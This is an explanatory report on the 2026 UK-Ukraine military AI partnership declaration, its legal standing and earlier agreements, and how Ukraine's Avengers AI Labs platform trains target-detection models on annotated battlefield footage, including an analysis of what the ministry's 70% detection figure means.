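# The UK-Ukraine military AI partnership and British access to Avengers AI Labs

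## Background: the war, the earlier agreements and the terms needed

On 24 August 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine and the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, met in Kyiv and signed a Joint Declaration of Intent on a UK-Ukraine Artificial Intelligence Partnership (the Declaration). The Declaration covers military AI and is not legally binding. That evening the Prime Minister's Office announced in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026) that Britain was set to become the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs. The Ukrainian defence ministry uses this platform, which Ukrainian sources call Avengers Labs, to let approved companies train and test AI models on battlefield footage. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that British companies and researchers are to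 use the footage for their own systems. In return Britain offered Ukraine help from British universities, researchers and technology companies.

### Why both armies want AI on their drones

Since Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, small drones have taken over a large part of the fighting, mostly because they are cheap. Scout drones relieve one another to watch a stretch of ground more or less continuously, using infrared cameras at night. When something moves there, another crew can send a first-person-view drone, a small quadcopter with an explosive charge that the pilot steers into the target through video goggles. It costs some hundreds of dollars, while a Javelin anti-tank missile costs well over a hundred thousand. Both armies fly so many drones that crews will very likely spot a vehicle in the open near the front and can attack it soon afterward.

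Behind the front line, Russia sends long-range one-way attack drones, many of them of the Iranian-designed Shahed type, at Ukrainian cities and power stations. It launched about 6,500 one-way attack drones in March 2026, according to the UK Government's *UK announces biggest ever drone package for Ukraine to push back Putin*, or about 210 a day. An air-defence missile usually costs far more than the drone it destroys, so Ukraine has a strong reason to want cheap drones that can intercept them.

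The obvious defence is to attack the radio signals on which most drones depend. A first-person-view drone needs a link to send video to its pilot and receive steering commands. A long-range drone needs satellite navigation, and signals from satellites some 20,000 kilometres up are so faint at the ground that a modest transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. The link to the pilot is weakest in the final dive, when trees and buildings come between the drone and its crew. If the target carries a jammer, the interference also grows stronger as the drone gets closer. The pilot's picture then breaks up in the last seconds, causing the drone to miss.

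Armies have several ways around jamming. Crews change frequencies. They also fly drones that unspool a thin optical fibre behind them, which jammers cannot affect, though the spool adds weight and the fibre limits where the drone can go. A third way is to put enough computing power on the drone that it no longer needs the link. In this method, called terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen while the picture is still good, and a program on board tracks the target and steers the drone over the last stretch. A related kind of program can navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored images. Letting a drone search for targets by itself goes further and is far more disputed.

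Jamming is the most pressing reason for putting AI on drones, but a shortage of people is another. Each first-person-view drone flight needs a trained pilot, who has to sit fairly near the front. The Ukrainian defence ministry gives saving soldiers as a reason for autonomy, and its *Artificial intelligence in warfare* states the aim of running missions with as few people on the battlefield as possible.

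### Models, annotated frames and DELTA

In this report, a model is a program that has learned from examples to do a task, such as finding a tank in a video image. Developers collect a large number of examples, called the training data, and use them to train the program to recognize what tanks have in common. People tried for decades to write rules for what a tank looks like from above, but that approach works badly because the same tank looks very different in snow and under a tree.

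The training examples are annotated frames, which are single images from video in which someone has drawn a box around each object and labelled it, for example as a howitzer or infantry. In outline, the model receives a frame without the boxes and predicts where each object is and what it is. A training procedure compares the prediction with the annotation and adjusts the numbers inside the model, often many millions of them, so that its prediction for a similar frame would be slightly closer. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. The developers then test the model on frames they had held back, because a model can do well on the frames it was trained on and still be useless on new ones.

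This is why real battlefield footage is in such demand. A model works best on the kind of picture it was trained on, and peacetime pictures of weapons look very different from footage of them in combat. A parade photograph shows a clean vehicle, side on, in daylight. In video from a scout drone, the vehicle is a few dozen grey pixels, half hidden by netting, with a home-made cage welded over the turret and the image smeared by interference. In infrared, it is a warm patch where the engine is. The enemy also keeps introducing new cages, decoys and drones, so a collection becomes outdated unless new footage is added.

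InternetUA's *Міноборони відкрило доступ до 5 млн кадрів із поля бою* (2026), a report on the opening of Avengers to Ukrainian companies, relays the Defence Ministry's argument that private firms could not gather a dataset of the same size and quality. The ministry was advertising its own product, but the argument is hard to dispute, because even a company that can buy cameras and hire annotators cannot keep thousands of drones over a Russian trench line for years.

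The footage was collected through DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. Drone crews feed their video into it, units add reports of what they have found, and DELTA combines these into one picture of the front that headquarters and crews share. DELTA was built to help people fight, and the store of combat video was a valuable by-product. The Jerusalem Post reported that most of the 5 million annotated images in Avengers come from DELTA. The defence ministry's Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies built both systems. A model trained on the collection now helps to search the drone video in DELTA, more than 100,000 streams of it a month.

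### What the two governments had already promised

Britain and Ukraine had been making agreements about defence technology for two and a half years before the Declaration. Nearly all of them addressed information sharing, though what the two sides meant by "information" changed a good deal over that period.

The UK and Ukraine signed the first of these agreements, the ten-year *Agreement on Security Co-operation* (2024), on 12 January 2024. They agreed to promote the exchange of information on defence research and development, with a view to joint projects, and to share intelligence to help Ukraine detect and disrupt Russian aggression, espionage and cyber-attacks. Britain provides most of the help in the agreement, through £2.5 billion of military support for 2024, training, and advice on running a defence ministry. In the technology clause, Ukraine agreed to protect any British designs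 and intellectual property it received. Looking ahead to a more equal arrangement, the two countries also say they want Ukraine's forces to become strong enough to help defend Britain if it is attacked.

A year later, on 16 January 2025, Zelenskyy and Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, signed the 100 Year Partnership in Kyiv. It has two parts. The first is a short and very general treaty, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *One Hundred Year Partnership Agreement* (2025). Under Article 1, the parties "shall" deepen defence cooperation and transfer technologies for the joint production of weapons. The treaty mentions AI only once, in the preamble, in a list of promising technologies that includes quantum computing and biotechnology. No article deals with battlefield data. Either side can leave the treaty on six months' notice. UK Parliament's official timeline, *One Hundred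 Year Partnership Agreement* (2025), shows that scrutiny ended on 1 May 2025, after a debate in the House of Lords, and that the government was then free to ratify the treaty.

The second part, the UK Government's *UK-Ukraine 100 Year Partnership Declaration* (2025), contains the detail. In it, the two governments agreed to exchange "practical experience" in all domains of warfare and to set up a Joint Innovation Taskforce to speed up the transfer of technology. Britain committed at least £3 billion a year in military aid until 2030/31. AI and drones are covered under science and technology, where the two sides planned to use Ukraine's experience with AI-enhanced drones to develop civilian applications. In the security chapter, they promised to share "intelligence, data and information" about organised crime.

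Ukraine first agreed to share front-line data with British companies on 23 June 2025, when Starmer and Zelenskyy reached a three-year technology-sharing agreement in London. The UK Government's *Front line drone technology to fuel UK - Ukraine partnership* promised that "technology data sets" from the front would go into British production lines. The data was needed because drone technology in Ukraine changes every six weeks on average, so a British factory using last year's designs would build obsolete drones. British firms would use the data to build drones in large numbers for Ukraine.

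This agreement grew into the Lyra programme, a set of joint development projects that Janes described as part of a shift from donating weapons to procuring them jointly. The first project was Octopus, a drone that intercepts Shaheds. Britain planned to build thousands a month for Ukraine, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *UK reveals plans to manufacture interceptor drones for Ukraine* (2025). In October 2025 the two defence ministries followed up with a statement of intent and a working group to coordinate the Lyra projects, Ukrainska Pravda reported in *UK and Ukraine form group to coordinate battlefield technology projects* (2025).

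Octopus is also the best available evidence of what "data" meant at this stage. British officials often said that the drone used front-line battlefield data. In Janes's report on the drone, a representative explained that this meant learning what Ukraine needed and what its soldiers had found out from using the weapon. Such customer feedback can't be used to train an AI model, as battlefield footage can, but it is useful to a manufacturer and probably covers most of what a factory needs to know every six weeks.

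The last agreement before the Declaration dates from 17 March 2026, when Zelenskyy visited Downing Street. Its text, the UK Government's *UK-Ukraine joint statement* (2026), goes further on data than any earlier agreement. In the part on mutual security, the two leaders recognised the growing role of "data that has been captured during the war" in developing ways to protect forces and infrastructure. In the part on industry, they wanted effective data-sharing to underpin Lyra, and they welcomed a licence to make Octopus in Britain. In the sixth part, on exchanging information, they undertook to speed up cooperation, which "may include" reports on the current military situation, technical data on new threats, and analysis for defence planning. They also undertook to explore secure channels for sharing this information.

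The exchange in the sixth part does not seem to cover Avengers. It is between governments, and its stated uses are awareness, faster decisions and a better understanding of how well equipment performs. The text never mentions training models or artificial intelligence. This is a little surprising, because Ukraine had by then begun to open combat data for training drone AI, as Ukrainska Pravda noted in *Defence Ministry launches A1 Defense AI Center to accelerate AI use* (2026).

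A separate item in that day's announcements was British funding for an AI centre inside the Ukrainian defence ministry. The UK Government's *Ukraine Defence Partnership set to boost global production and national security* (2026) puts the sum at £500,000 and adds that Britain expects to learn from the centre's work for its own defence. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches first AI center of excellence* names it as the Defense AI Center "A1" and acknowledges the British government's support for the launch. The centre's tasks are to analyse combat data, forecast enemy actions, and develop autonomous systems and new command tools.

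Half a million pounds is about one six-thousandth of £3 billion a year, but it seems to have brought British and Ukrainian thinking somewhat closer. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said at the launch that he wanted an army that ran on AI and relied on quick innovation, autonomy and "network superiority". Five months later, the Declaration used almost the same formula, "rapid innovation, autonomous systems, and network advantage".

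### The visit to Kyiv

Burnham, Britain's new prime minister, received Zelenskyy in July 2026 as his first foreign guest, and the two countries used the visit to show British technology going to Ukraine. Britain gave Ukraine the intellectual property for Stone Cloak, an electronic jammer that helps Ukrainian forces keep their drones flying, so that Ukraine could mass-produce it, according to the UK Government's *Unbreakable bond between UK and Ukraine will continue under my government* (2026). Britain had already given Ukraine thousands of the devices.

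Burnham made the return visit, his first trip abroad as prime minister, on the 35th anniversary of Ukraine's independence. The Prime Minister's Office's *Britain is 100% behind you* (2026), published just after midnight that day, lists the anniversary events, an award to the British people, a decision on the SCALP long-range missile, and a meeting of the Coalition of the Willing, the group of countries supporting Ukraine that Britain and France lead. It does not mention the AI partnership, which Downing Street announced in the separate release at 6pm British time.

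After the coalition met, Burnham and Zelenskyy held separate talks. The UK Government's *PM meeting with President Zelenskyy of Ukraine* (2026) records that they agreed other countries had to do more to help Ukraine through the coming winter. The Declaration came on a day of ceremony and solidarity, when both leaders had good reasons to want something to sign. That is not evidence against the Declaration, but it makes its wording more informative than the speeches.

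The earlier agreements had promised British firms designs and lessons from the front, and had promised the British government military information. The August offer was more specific. It provided annotated frames for training models, on an existing platform that the Ukrainian ministry had opened to Ukrainian companies only two weeks before.

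## What the two leaders signed

The offer of annotated frames appears in the press release of 24 August but not in the Declaration that Zelenskyy and Burnham signed. The Declaration is about 500 words long and has a preamble, five numbered parts and a closing sentence in which the two leaders state that it "does not create legally binding obligations".

### What a declaration of intent is

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law once it is in force. A state that breaks it must stop the breach and repair the damage, and if the breach is serious, the other side may suspend or end the treaty. Often no court can enforce this, because the International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The state is still bound, though, and if it ignores its obligations, other countries will be warier of signing treaties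 with it.

A memorandum of understanding between governments differs from a treaty in what the signatories intend, though it can look similar, with numbered paragraphs and two signatures. Under British Foreign Office guidance, quoted in a Council of Europe paper, a memorandum records "commitments" in wording that shows the two sides do not intend it to be legally binding. If one government breaks its word, the other can protest or stop cooperating, but it has no claim to compensation.

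A contract is binding under the law of a particular country, and a court there can order whoever breaks it to pay damages. States also sign contracts, for example to buy ammunition. In English law, a document's title does not determine whether it is a contract. The University of Cambridge warns its staff in its guidance *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)* that a memorandum of understanding still creates a contract if it contains an offer, an acceptance and an intention to create legal relations.

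The signatories of a declaration of intent announce what they plan to do. It has the same legal standing as a memorandum if they do not mean it to be binding, but it is usually vaguer. A memorandum tends to set out who does what, for how long, and how either side can leave, while a declaration of intent may state only the aims. The Ukrainian outlet Babel, in *Ukraine and Britain will jointly develop military technologies based on AI*, called the August document a "letter of intent", which companies often sign before they negotiate a contract.

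Titles can also mislead in agreements between states. In 2017 the International Court of Justice ruled that a memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia was a binding treaty. The case came up again in June 2026 at the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that works on clarifying international law. There Rolf Einar Fife, in *Non-legally binding international agreements* (2026), presented a committee's draft conclusions on how to tell treaties from non-binding agreements. The committee considers an explicit non-binding clause "normally sufficient" to show what the signatories intended, but it allows for exceptions because other provisions might contradict the clause. The members discussed one awkward case, an agreement with both a non-binding clause and a clause on settling disputes.

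Nothing in the Declaration seriously contradicts its non-binding clause. It has no procedure for disputes and no date of entry into force. In the slides *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions, terminology*, Hill (2024), a treaty lawyer who advises the Foreign Office, lists the words British drafters use in treaties beside those they use in non-binding documents. Treaties use "shall" where non-binding documents use "will", and the Declaration uses "will" throughout. The drafters did slip twice, writing "each Party's" and "mutually agreed", which Hill lists as treaty terms. A court seems unlikely to give those words much weight, because the non-binding clause in the Declaration's last sentence is so plain.

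### The text, part by part

Much of the preamble comes from the joint statement that the UK Government published in March 2026. The preamble repeats the statement's sentence about Ukraine's contribution to European and NATO security almost word for word, but changes Ukraine's "extensive" operational experience to "unparalleled". It also adds an ambition to lead in the "safe, responsible, and operationally decisive" use of defence AI. The text has no rule on how much control people should keep over weapons, so "safe" and "responsible" seem to mean whatever the two governments already take them to mean.

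Under the heading of strategic vision, the leaders promise to act as "close partners" in developing AI-enabled armed forces. They want to strengthen Ukraine's advantage on the battlefield and develop a next generation of "AI-driven Armed Forces". It isn't clear from that sentence whose forces these are, but the preamble refers to forces on which both nations and their allies will depend, so the British army is meant to benefit as well.

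The cooperation has three pillars: government to government, industry, and academia and research. The UK Government text lists "co-developed models, secure data and compute pathways, and joint assurance" as work for the governments. The leaders did not define "secure data and compute pathways" or "joint assurance".

Compute is processing power, especially the specialised chips on which developers train models. A secure pathway is presumably an approved route by which a model can reach its training data. The Declaration's wording would allow Ukraine to send footage over a protected link to computers in Britain, or British developers to bring their models to computers that Ukraine controls. The choice matters greatly to Ukraine because footage from the front can reveal where units were and how they fight, and nobody can reliably recover it once it has left the country. Avengers brings the model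 to the data, in a closed environment from which companies cannot download the footage.

Assurance means gathering evidence that a system does what it should, both before anyone relies on it and afterward. For a model that finds tanks, engineers would measure how many tanks it misses and how often it mistakes a tractor for one, then check whether those error rates change in fog or in a country with different vegetation. Joint assurance could mean that British and Ukrainian engineers run such tests together, or that each country accepts the other's results. The second option would save more time but would probably be harder to agree on, because the two armies face such different risks. Ukraine is under attack and may reasonably use a model that a peacetime army would test for another year.

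Companies are to develop, test and deploy AI under "government-to-government arrangements" and work on "agreed operational problem sets". This means the governments choose the military problems and the companies try to solve them. The British competition that opened in September follows this pattern.

The four subjects for universities and research institutes are autonomy, AI assurance, cyber security and synthetic data. Synthetic data is computer-generated training material. For example, a graphics program can draw a thousand overhead views of a howitzer in snow and record the howitzer's position in each, so no annotator has to mark it. This is most useful for things that cameras have rarely caught, such as a vehicle that Russia has only just introduced. It might also let Ukraine share useful data without handing over real footage. But a model can learn the quirks of the graphics program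 and then fail on images from a real camera, so developers still need real frames to test it on.

The Declaration's principles mostly protect what each side brings. Cooperation is to respect "the sovereignty of each Party's assets and data", which leaves Ukraine in charge of its footage and Britain in charge of its software. The Declaration has no rule on who owns a model that a British company has trained on Ukrainian footage. Such a model contains no footage as such, but it would be worth much less without it. The leaders promise only "trusted safeguards" on intellectual property.

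They promise the same for export controls, the laws that require companies to get a government licence before exporting weapons or the software and know-how behind them. These safeguards are to follow national law, so the Declaration does not relax existing rules. A British firm that wants to send a targeting model to Ukraine may still need a licence from the British government.

Another principle is NATO interoperability, meaning that allied forces can use one another's information and equipment. Even a model that is good at finding tanks is of little use to a British headquarters that cannot read the format of its reports. The two leaders also plan to extend the results of the partnership to "trusted allies and partners", but only by mutual agreement, so on paper either government can veto passing a jointly developed model to a third country.

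The text covers leadership and oversight in one sentence, nearly all of it about leadership. The president and the prime minister will steward the partnership "at the highest political level", while "senior Defence leads" drive delivery. The text does not name these leads, set up a committee or require anyone to report on progress. The Lyra programme, by comparison, has had a joint working group since October 2025.

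Finally, the leaders resolve to proceed on a "pilot-first basis". They will start with small trials, giving priority to work already under way, rather than negotiate a complete framework first. This is sensible given how fast drones change in this war. "Further arrangements" are to follow "within the next few months".

In Hill's list, "arrangements" is the non-binding counterpart of "agreement". An earlier text, the UK government's *Declaration of Intent*, was more definite about what should come next. Britain, France and Ukraine signed it in January 2026, and it refers to "the conclusion of an international agreement" with the countries taking part in a multinational force to be deployed to Ukraine. The AI partnership could go through all its promised stages without producing a binding document between the two states.

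### What the press release added

The British government published the declaration's text on its website at 6:09 pm on 24 August, nine minutes after the press release. Neither document states a sum of money. *The UK and Ukraine have signed a declaration on AI-enabled military capabilities* (Stanciuc, 2026), published by The Next Web the next morning, correctly reports that neither side had indicated any funding, but wrongly reports that neither had published the text. The £2 billion it mentions is money Britain has committed to an AI combat laboratory for its own army.

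The Declaration does not mention Avengers or promise Britain access to any Ukrainian data. Both are in the release, where the Prime Minister's Office worded the access differently in each part. In the headline, Britain "secures access". In the summary below, it is "set to become" the first international partner with access, and in the body, the deal "will enable access".

The cautious accounts are better because the document creates no obligations and does not mention the platform, so signing it could not by itself have given anyone access. The Jerusalem Post was less cautious, reporting that the signing made Britain the first international partner to access Avengers, while Babel described that access in the future tense.

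The idea of an exchange also comes from the release, in which Britain offers its help "in return" for the data. In the Declaration, the two sides promise each other only "mutual strategic benefit". The signed text doesn't tie one contribution to the other or list what each government owes, which matters if one later feels it has received too little.

Downing Street's release says the technology could also change air traffic control and train systems, and Burnham spoke of growth "in every postcode". A prime minister explaining a military agreement to voters has an obvious reason to mention civilian benefits. The Declaration does not mention civilian uses, and the release says the deal will focus on defence and national security first.

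On the day the leaders signed the agreement, Downing Street announced that several pilot projects had been rolled out with three British startups "as part of the agreement". The Declaration refers to cooperation "already underway", so it is more likely that the projects came first and were then brought into the partnership.

The release could still be true. The two governments had evidently reached an understanding about Avengers but chose to leave it out of the text they signed, so the public evidence that day for British access was an announcement by one of them.

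### If one side withdrew

If the Ukrainian defence ministry shut British users out of Avengers, perhaps because it suspected a leak, the British government could not sue over the Declaration or claim compensation under it. The sample memorandums in Hill's slides require six months' written notice to leave and include a promise to settle disputes by consultation or negotiation. The Declaration has neither term, so Ukraine could end their access without notice.

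British lawyers might then turn to the 100 Year Partnership treaty, which does bind Ukraine to deepen defence cooperation. Fife reported that some members of the International Law Commission noted that a non-binding agreement can still count as later practice when lawyers interpret a treaty. Britain could therefore argue that the Declaration shows what the two countries now understand by defence cooperation. The argument would be weak, because the Declaration does not mention Avengers and its principle of sovereignty over data supports Ukraine's right to close the platform.

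The AI Declaration is also less closely tied to the treaty than the detailed partnership declaration of January 2025 is. In the UK Government text, the January declaration opens by invoking a specific paragraph of the treaty, Article 11(3), whereas in the AI Declaration the leaders only recall the treaty in the preamble.

A British company that had signed a licence with the Ukrainian ministry could be in a stronger position than its own government, because it would probably have a contract. What it could claim would depend on the terms.

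If Britain instead pulled out and stopped the help from its universities and companies, Ukraine would have no legal claim either. But it would still have its footage, and it could respond by closing Avengers to British users. Britain has no comparable leverage within the partnership. However, it also supplies military aid outside the partnership, which Ukraine will not want to risk over a data platform. That aid probably does more to protect British access than anything in the Declaration.

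### Further arrangements and parliamentary scrutiny

By early December 2026, more than three months after the signing, no further arrangement between the two governments had appeared in public. "The next few months" is imprecise, so they had not clearly missed a deadline. The work had gone ahead in the meantime. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reported on 25 September that British firms could now access the data to develop drone AI. The two defence ministries must have agreed on some practical terms to allow this, and they may well have written them down.

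If they did, the public might never see the document. In April, the Foreign Office minister Baroness Chapman told the House of Lords in a written answer, *Treaties* (2026), that the government treats memorandums and similar instruments like other expressions of policy. She said some have to stay confidential because of their content or the other signatory's wishes, and gave defence as an example. So the lack of a published follow-up is only weak evidence that none exists.

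Parliament has little control over non-binding documents like the Declaration. UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements* explains that the government must normally lay a treaty that needs ratification before both Houses for 21 sitting days, and that the Commons can block it for as long as it keeps voting against it. But the government need not notify Parliament of a non-binding document, and MPs have no established route to a debate on one. If the Declaration had been a treaty, the 21 days could not have begun until September, because Parliament was on its summer break when Burnham signed it.

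Peers had been complaining about this for some time. In 2025 the House of Lords International Agreements Committee called for a central registry of significant non-binding instruments and for ministers to send the texts to Parliament, according to WiredGov's *Treaty scrutiny in Westminster*. In a debate on 16 March 2026, a speaker for the committee objected that scrutiny depends on an agreement's form rather than its substance, according to Parallel Parliament's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026). Two months later, in another answer under the heading *Treaties* (2026), the minister Seema Malhotra confirmed that the Foreign Office keeps no central list. She said departments may need to tell Parliament about instruments of public importance, for example in a written ministerial statement.

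The Declaration is a good example of what the committee had in mind, though the government did publish it at once. The loss to Parliament is also limited, because even a treaty does not guarantee a debate. Still, an agreement to train military AI on another country's combat footage is surely of public importance, and there is no sign that either House had debated it by early December. In June, before the deal existed, the MP Ben Obese-Jecty asked the defence secretary in a *Written question* (2026) about the merits of defence AI learning from DELTA.

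Ukraine's constitution gives the parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, the power to consent to binding treaties. The Declaration creates no obligations, so it did not need that consent. It is unclear whether any Rada committee has looked at the deal.

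## What Avengers AI Labs holds and how it trains models

The Declaration does not mention Avengers, so the way to learn what Ukraine is offering Britain is to look at the platform itself. Nearly all the public information comes from the Ukrainian defence ministry, which owns Avengers and wants companies to use it. The ministry has been fairly open about what the collection contains but has published very little about how well the resulting models work.

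### From a detector to a training platform

Avengers was at first the name of a finished program that finds Russian equipment in video. The ministry's Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies made the program. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* (Bondar, 2024) traces the Center's origins to Ukraine's volunteer programmers. The ministry founded the Center in 2021, and in 2023 the Center took over DELTA, which the volunteer group Aerorozvidka had started in 2016. In 2024 the Center's developers began adding AI to DELTA, at first to search video and text for enemy forces.

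On 23 September 2024 the ministry announced that the detector was finding 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, Ukrainska Pravda reported in *Ukrainian troops detect 12,000 targets weekly with help of AI* (2024). The detector ran inside Vezha, the part of DELTA that carries live video, and searched footage from drones and fixed cameras. It also reduced mistakes by tired operators, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. At 12,000 a week, the detector would find more than 600,000 pieces of equipment a year, far more than Russia has in Ukraine, so the count must include many repeated sightings of the same vehicles.

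Ukraine first showed the detector at an international conference that December, according to *Ukraine showcases battlefield technology at NATO Edge 24*, an article by NATO's communications agency, NCIA. The Express Tribune reported that the ministry declined to give further details of the technology.

At a defence technology summit in Lviv in 2025, Yurii Myronenko, then a deputy defence minister, said that talks on giving foreign companies access to the data were under way, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*. The Center set up the training platform early in 2026. In March the government adopted a resolution to let Ukrainian companies and foreign partners train models there, as the ministry announced in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data to partners*. On 10 August the ministry announced in *Ukrainian defense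 companies to train their own AI models* that it had granted Ukrainian companies access and that the first of them had signed licences.

The detector is one model trained on the collection, while the platform lets other people train their own models. The two share a name, so they are easy to confuse. The ministry's performance figures are for its own detector.

### The collection

Avengers holds more than 5 million annotated frames, and the ministry keeps adding to them. Most come from drones through DELTA. The Prime Minister's Office said the data comes from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors. The frames show tanks, artillery, air-defence systems and infantry, as well as Shaheds and reconnaissance drones in flight. Livingstone also mentions sensor data covering millions of detected objects. This probably means infrared imagery, since a camera can film everything on the ministry's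 list.

Played at 30 frames a second, the collection's five million frames would last about 46 hours. They are a tiny selection from Ukraine's drone footage. Ukraine has over 9,000 drones in the air, collecting many terabytes of footage every day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. Being selective makes the collection more useful, because neighbouring frames in a video are almost identical and the second adds hardly anything to what a model can learn from the first. The ministry says its frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights, which works out at no more than a few hundred frames per flight.

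In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's A1 centre, gave examples of the variety a model needs: how a tank looks from different angles, how an explosion appears in thermal imaging, and how drivers try to hide their vehicles. The ministry anonymises the material and delays its release to protect soldiers, so companies always train on slightly old data from the front.

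The ministry overstates a little when it calls the dataset unique. In June 2026 an American labelling company, Enabled Intelligence, began offering data from half a million hours of Ukrainian drone footage, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (2026). Approved users in NATO countries can get it. One collection is measured in hours of footage and the other in annotated frames, so their sizes cannot be compared directly. The American company probably cannot match the daily supply of new video from an army's own battle-management system.

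### One frame, from the drone to the detector

Suppose a scout drone films a Russian howitzer under camouflage netting at dusk. The ministry has described only parts of what happens next, but developers train most detectors in much the same way, so the general process is clear.

The drone's video reaches DELTA through Vezha. Myronenko said in Lviv that thousands of videos are added to the dataset every day, and somebody has to choose which frames to keep. Useful frames differ from those already in the collection, perhaps because the netting is new or the light is poor. Developers also need frames with no target in them, because a model trained without examples of tractors or burnt-out wrecks is likely to misidentify them as tanks.

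An annotator then draws a box around the howitzer and picks a label from a list. The barrel may stick out from under the netting, and the annotator has to know whether the box should include it. The gun may also be a wooden decoy. Annotators need written rules for such cases, because if half of them box the netting and the other half only the gun, the model is trained on contradictory examples. Ukraine has a dedicated team of specialists for this work.

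The frame now goes into either the training set or the test set. Developers should divide the footage by flight rather than by frame. Otherwise a frame of the howitzer could go into training and an almost identical one, filmed a second later, into the test. The model would pass that test because it had trained on nearly the same picture, and its score would be a poor measure of how well it recognises howitzers elsewhere.

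Myronenko told UNITED24 Media that developers submit their training and validation code to the platform, where the training takes place. Companies do not receive the battlefield frames used for training. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from millions of ordinary photographs to pick out edges, wheels and shadows, then use the battlefield frames to adapt it to military targets.

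The trained model draws boxes on a new image and gives each a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Engineers test it by comparing its boxes with the annotators' boxes on frames it has not trained on. Two boxes commonly count as a match if the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover together. Engineers also choose a confidence threshold, and the program ignores any box that scores below it.

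Once a model is good enough, the army can run it on live video. James Andreasen, an American army officer who spent six months with the US mission that assists Ukraine's forces, describes the process in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. An operator has about thirty video feeds on a screen. The detector searches the connected video and flashes an alert beside a feed when it finds a probable vehicle. A person identifies the object from the picture and publishes it to DELTA with its coordinates, the time and the image. Nearby crews can then see it on their own maps.

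The person's decision could also help to train the next model, since a frame with a confirmed howitzer needs little more work to become an annotated one. But if new frames came mainly from alerts, the collection would fill up with the kinds of target the detector already finds and leave out the well-hidden guns it misses. Annotators have to search ordinary footage to find those.

### Why labelling costs more than filming

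The army already flies its drones to fight, so collecting the video costs the ministry almost nothing extra apart from storage, but labelling it takes up people who could be doing other work. The ministry has not published its labelling times. If an annotator took 30 seconds per frame, 5 million frames would take about 42,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work for one person, and having a second person check the labels would add to that. The ministry also cannot simply send secret footage to the cheap labelling firms that many civilian AI companies use.

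Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen AI developers, drone makers and military insiders in Ukraine, who likewise consistently said that battlefield data varies greatly in quality. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by the name Walrus said the difficulty was getting enough data that people had properly labelled and cleaned. He said this work and the training itself were the most expensive and time-consuming parts of making a good model. In his experience, the quality of the data and labels is "far more important than the quality of the model itself".

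Bad labels do a lot of harm. If an annotator overlooks a tank at the edge of a frame, training treats the model's correct detection of it as an error and makes that detection less likely. A few such frames among millions hardly matter, but annotators tend to overlook the same things, such as small or half-hidden vehicles, and the model then learns to overlook them too.

Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, put more weight on quantity and said his company had trained its AI on millions of videos. He also credited consistent, high-quality training, so he and Walrus may disagree only slightly. The head of Enabled Intelligence told DefenseScoop that drone footage is valuable only once someone has done the hard work on it. His company sells that work, but Walrus reached the same view without having such a product to sell.

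Brian Streem, who runs the drone navigation company Vermeer, was the most sceptical. He said a team of AI engineers who received this "magical data" would first ask what anyone wanted them to do with it. He seems right that the data's value depends on the task, since a collection of labelled howitzers is excellent for finding howitzers but of little use for steering a drone around trees. Avengers still saves a company the work of labelling if the existing labels fit its problem.

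### What "70% of all enemy targets" means

The ministry said in August 2026 that its detector processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, by day and by night.

The number of streams shows how widely the army uses the detector. It has doubled since 2025, when Myronenko put it at 50,000, and now comes to about 3,300 a day. No army could spare enough people to watch them all attentively. But a poor detector can process as many streams as a good one, so the measure of quality is the 70% figure.

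That figure is a detection rate, the share of the real targets in view that a model finds. Engineers call it recall. It does not count false alarms. For those one needs the precision, which is the share of the model's detections that are real targets. Here is a hypothetical example of two models that search the same video, in which annotators have counted 100 real targets:

| | Model A | Model B |
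|---|---|---|
| Real targets in view | 100 | 100 |
| Real targets found | 70 | 70 |
| False alarms | 30 | 630 |
| All detections | 100 | 700 |
| Detection rate | 70 / 100 = 70% | 70 / 100 = 70% |
| Precision | 70 / 100 = 70% | 70 / 700 = 10% |

An operator using Model A could take most alerts seriously. With Model B, nine alerts in ten would be wrong, and the operator would probably soon start ignoring them. The ministry's 70% figure is consistent with either model, because the ministry has published no false-alarm rate.

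If engineers lower the confidence threshold, the program reports more doubtful boxes, so it finds more of the hidden tanks but also raises more false alarms. A program could reach a high detection rate by putting boxes around almost everything, so researchers normally report both measures, or a curve that shows how one changes with the other.

Precision is harder to achieve on live video than tests on selected frames suggest. Many test frames contain a target, whereas a scout drone may spend an hour over empty fields. If a model raised only one false alarm per hour of video and each stream lasted an hour, operators handling 100,000 streams a month would still have to dismiss about 3,300 false alarms every day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many people share the work. In DELTA a person checks each alert, so a false one mostly wastes attention, but on a drone that acts on its own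 detections, it could waste a weapon or kill someone.

The word "all" is also a problem, because the ministry cannot know how many targets there are along the whole front. Nobody has counted the ones that cameras did not film. Andreasen's version is more sensible. It has the ministry reporting that the detector identifies 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes. *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, an earlier article that the ministry wrote for the government website Digital State UA, also limits the 70% to vehicles and equipment.

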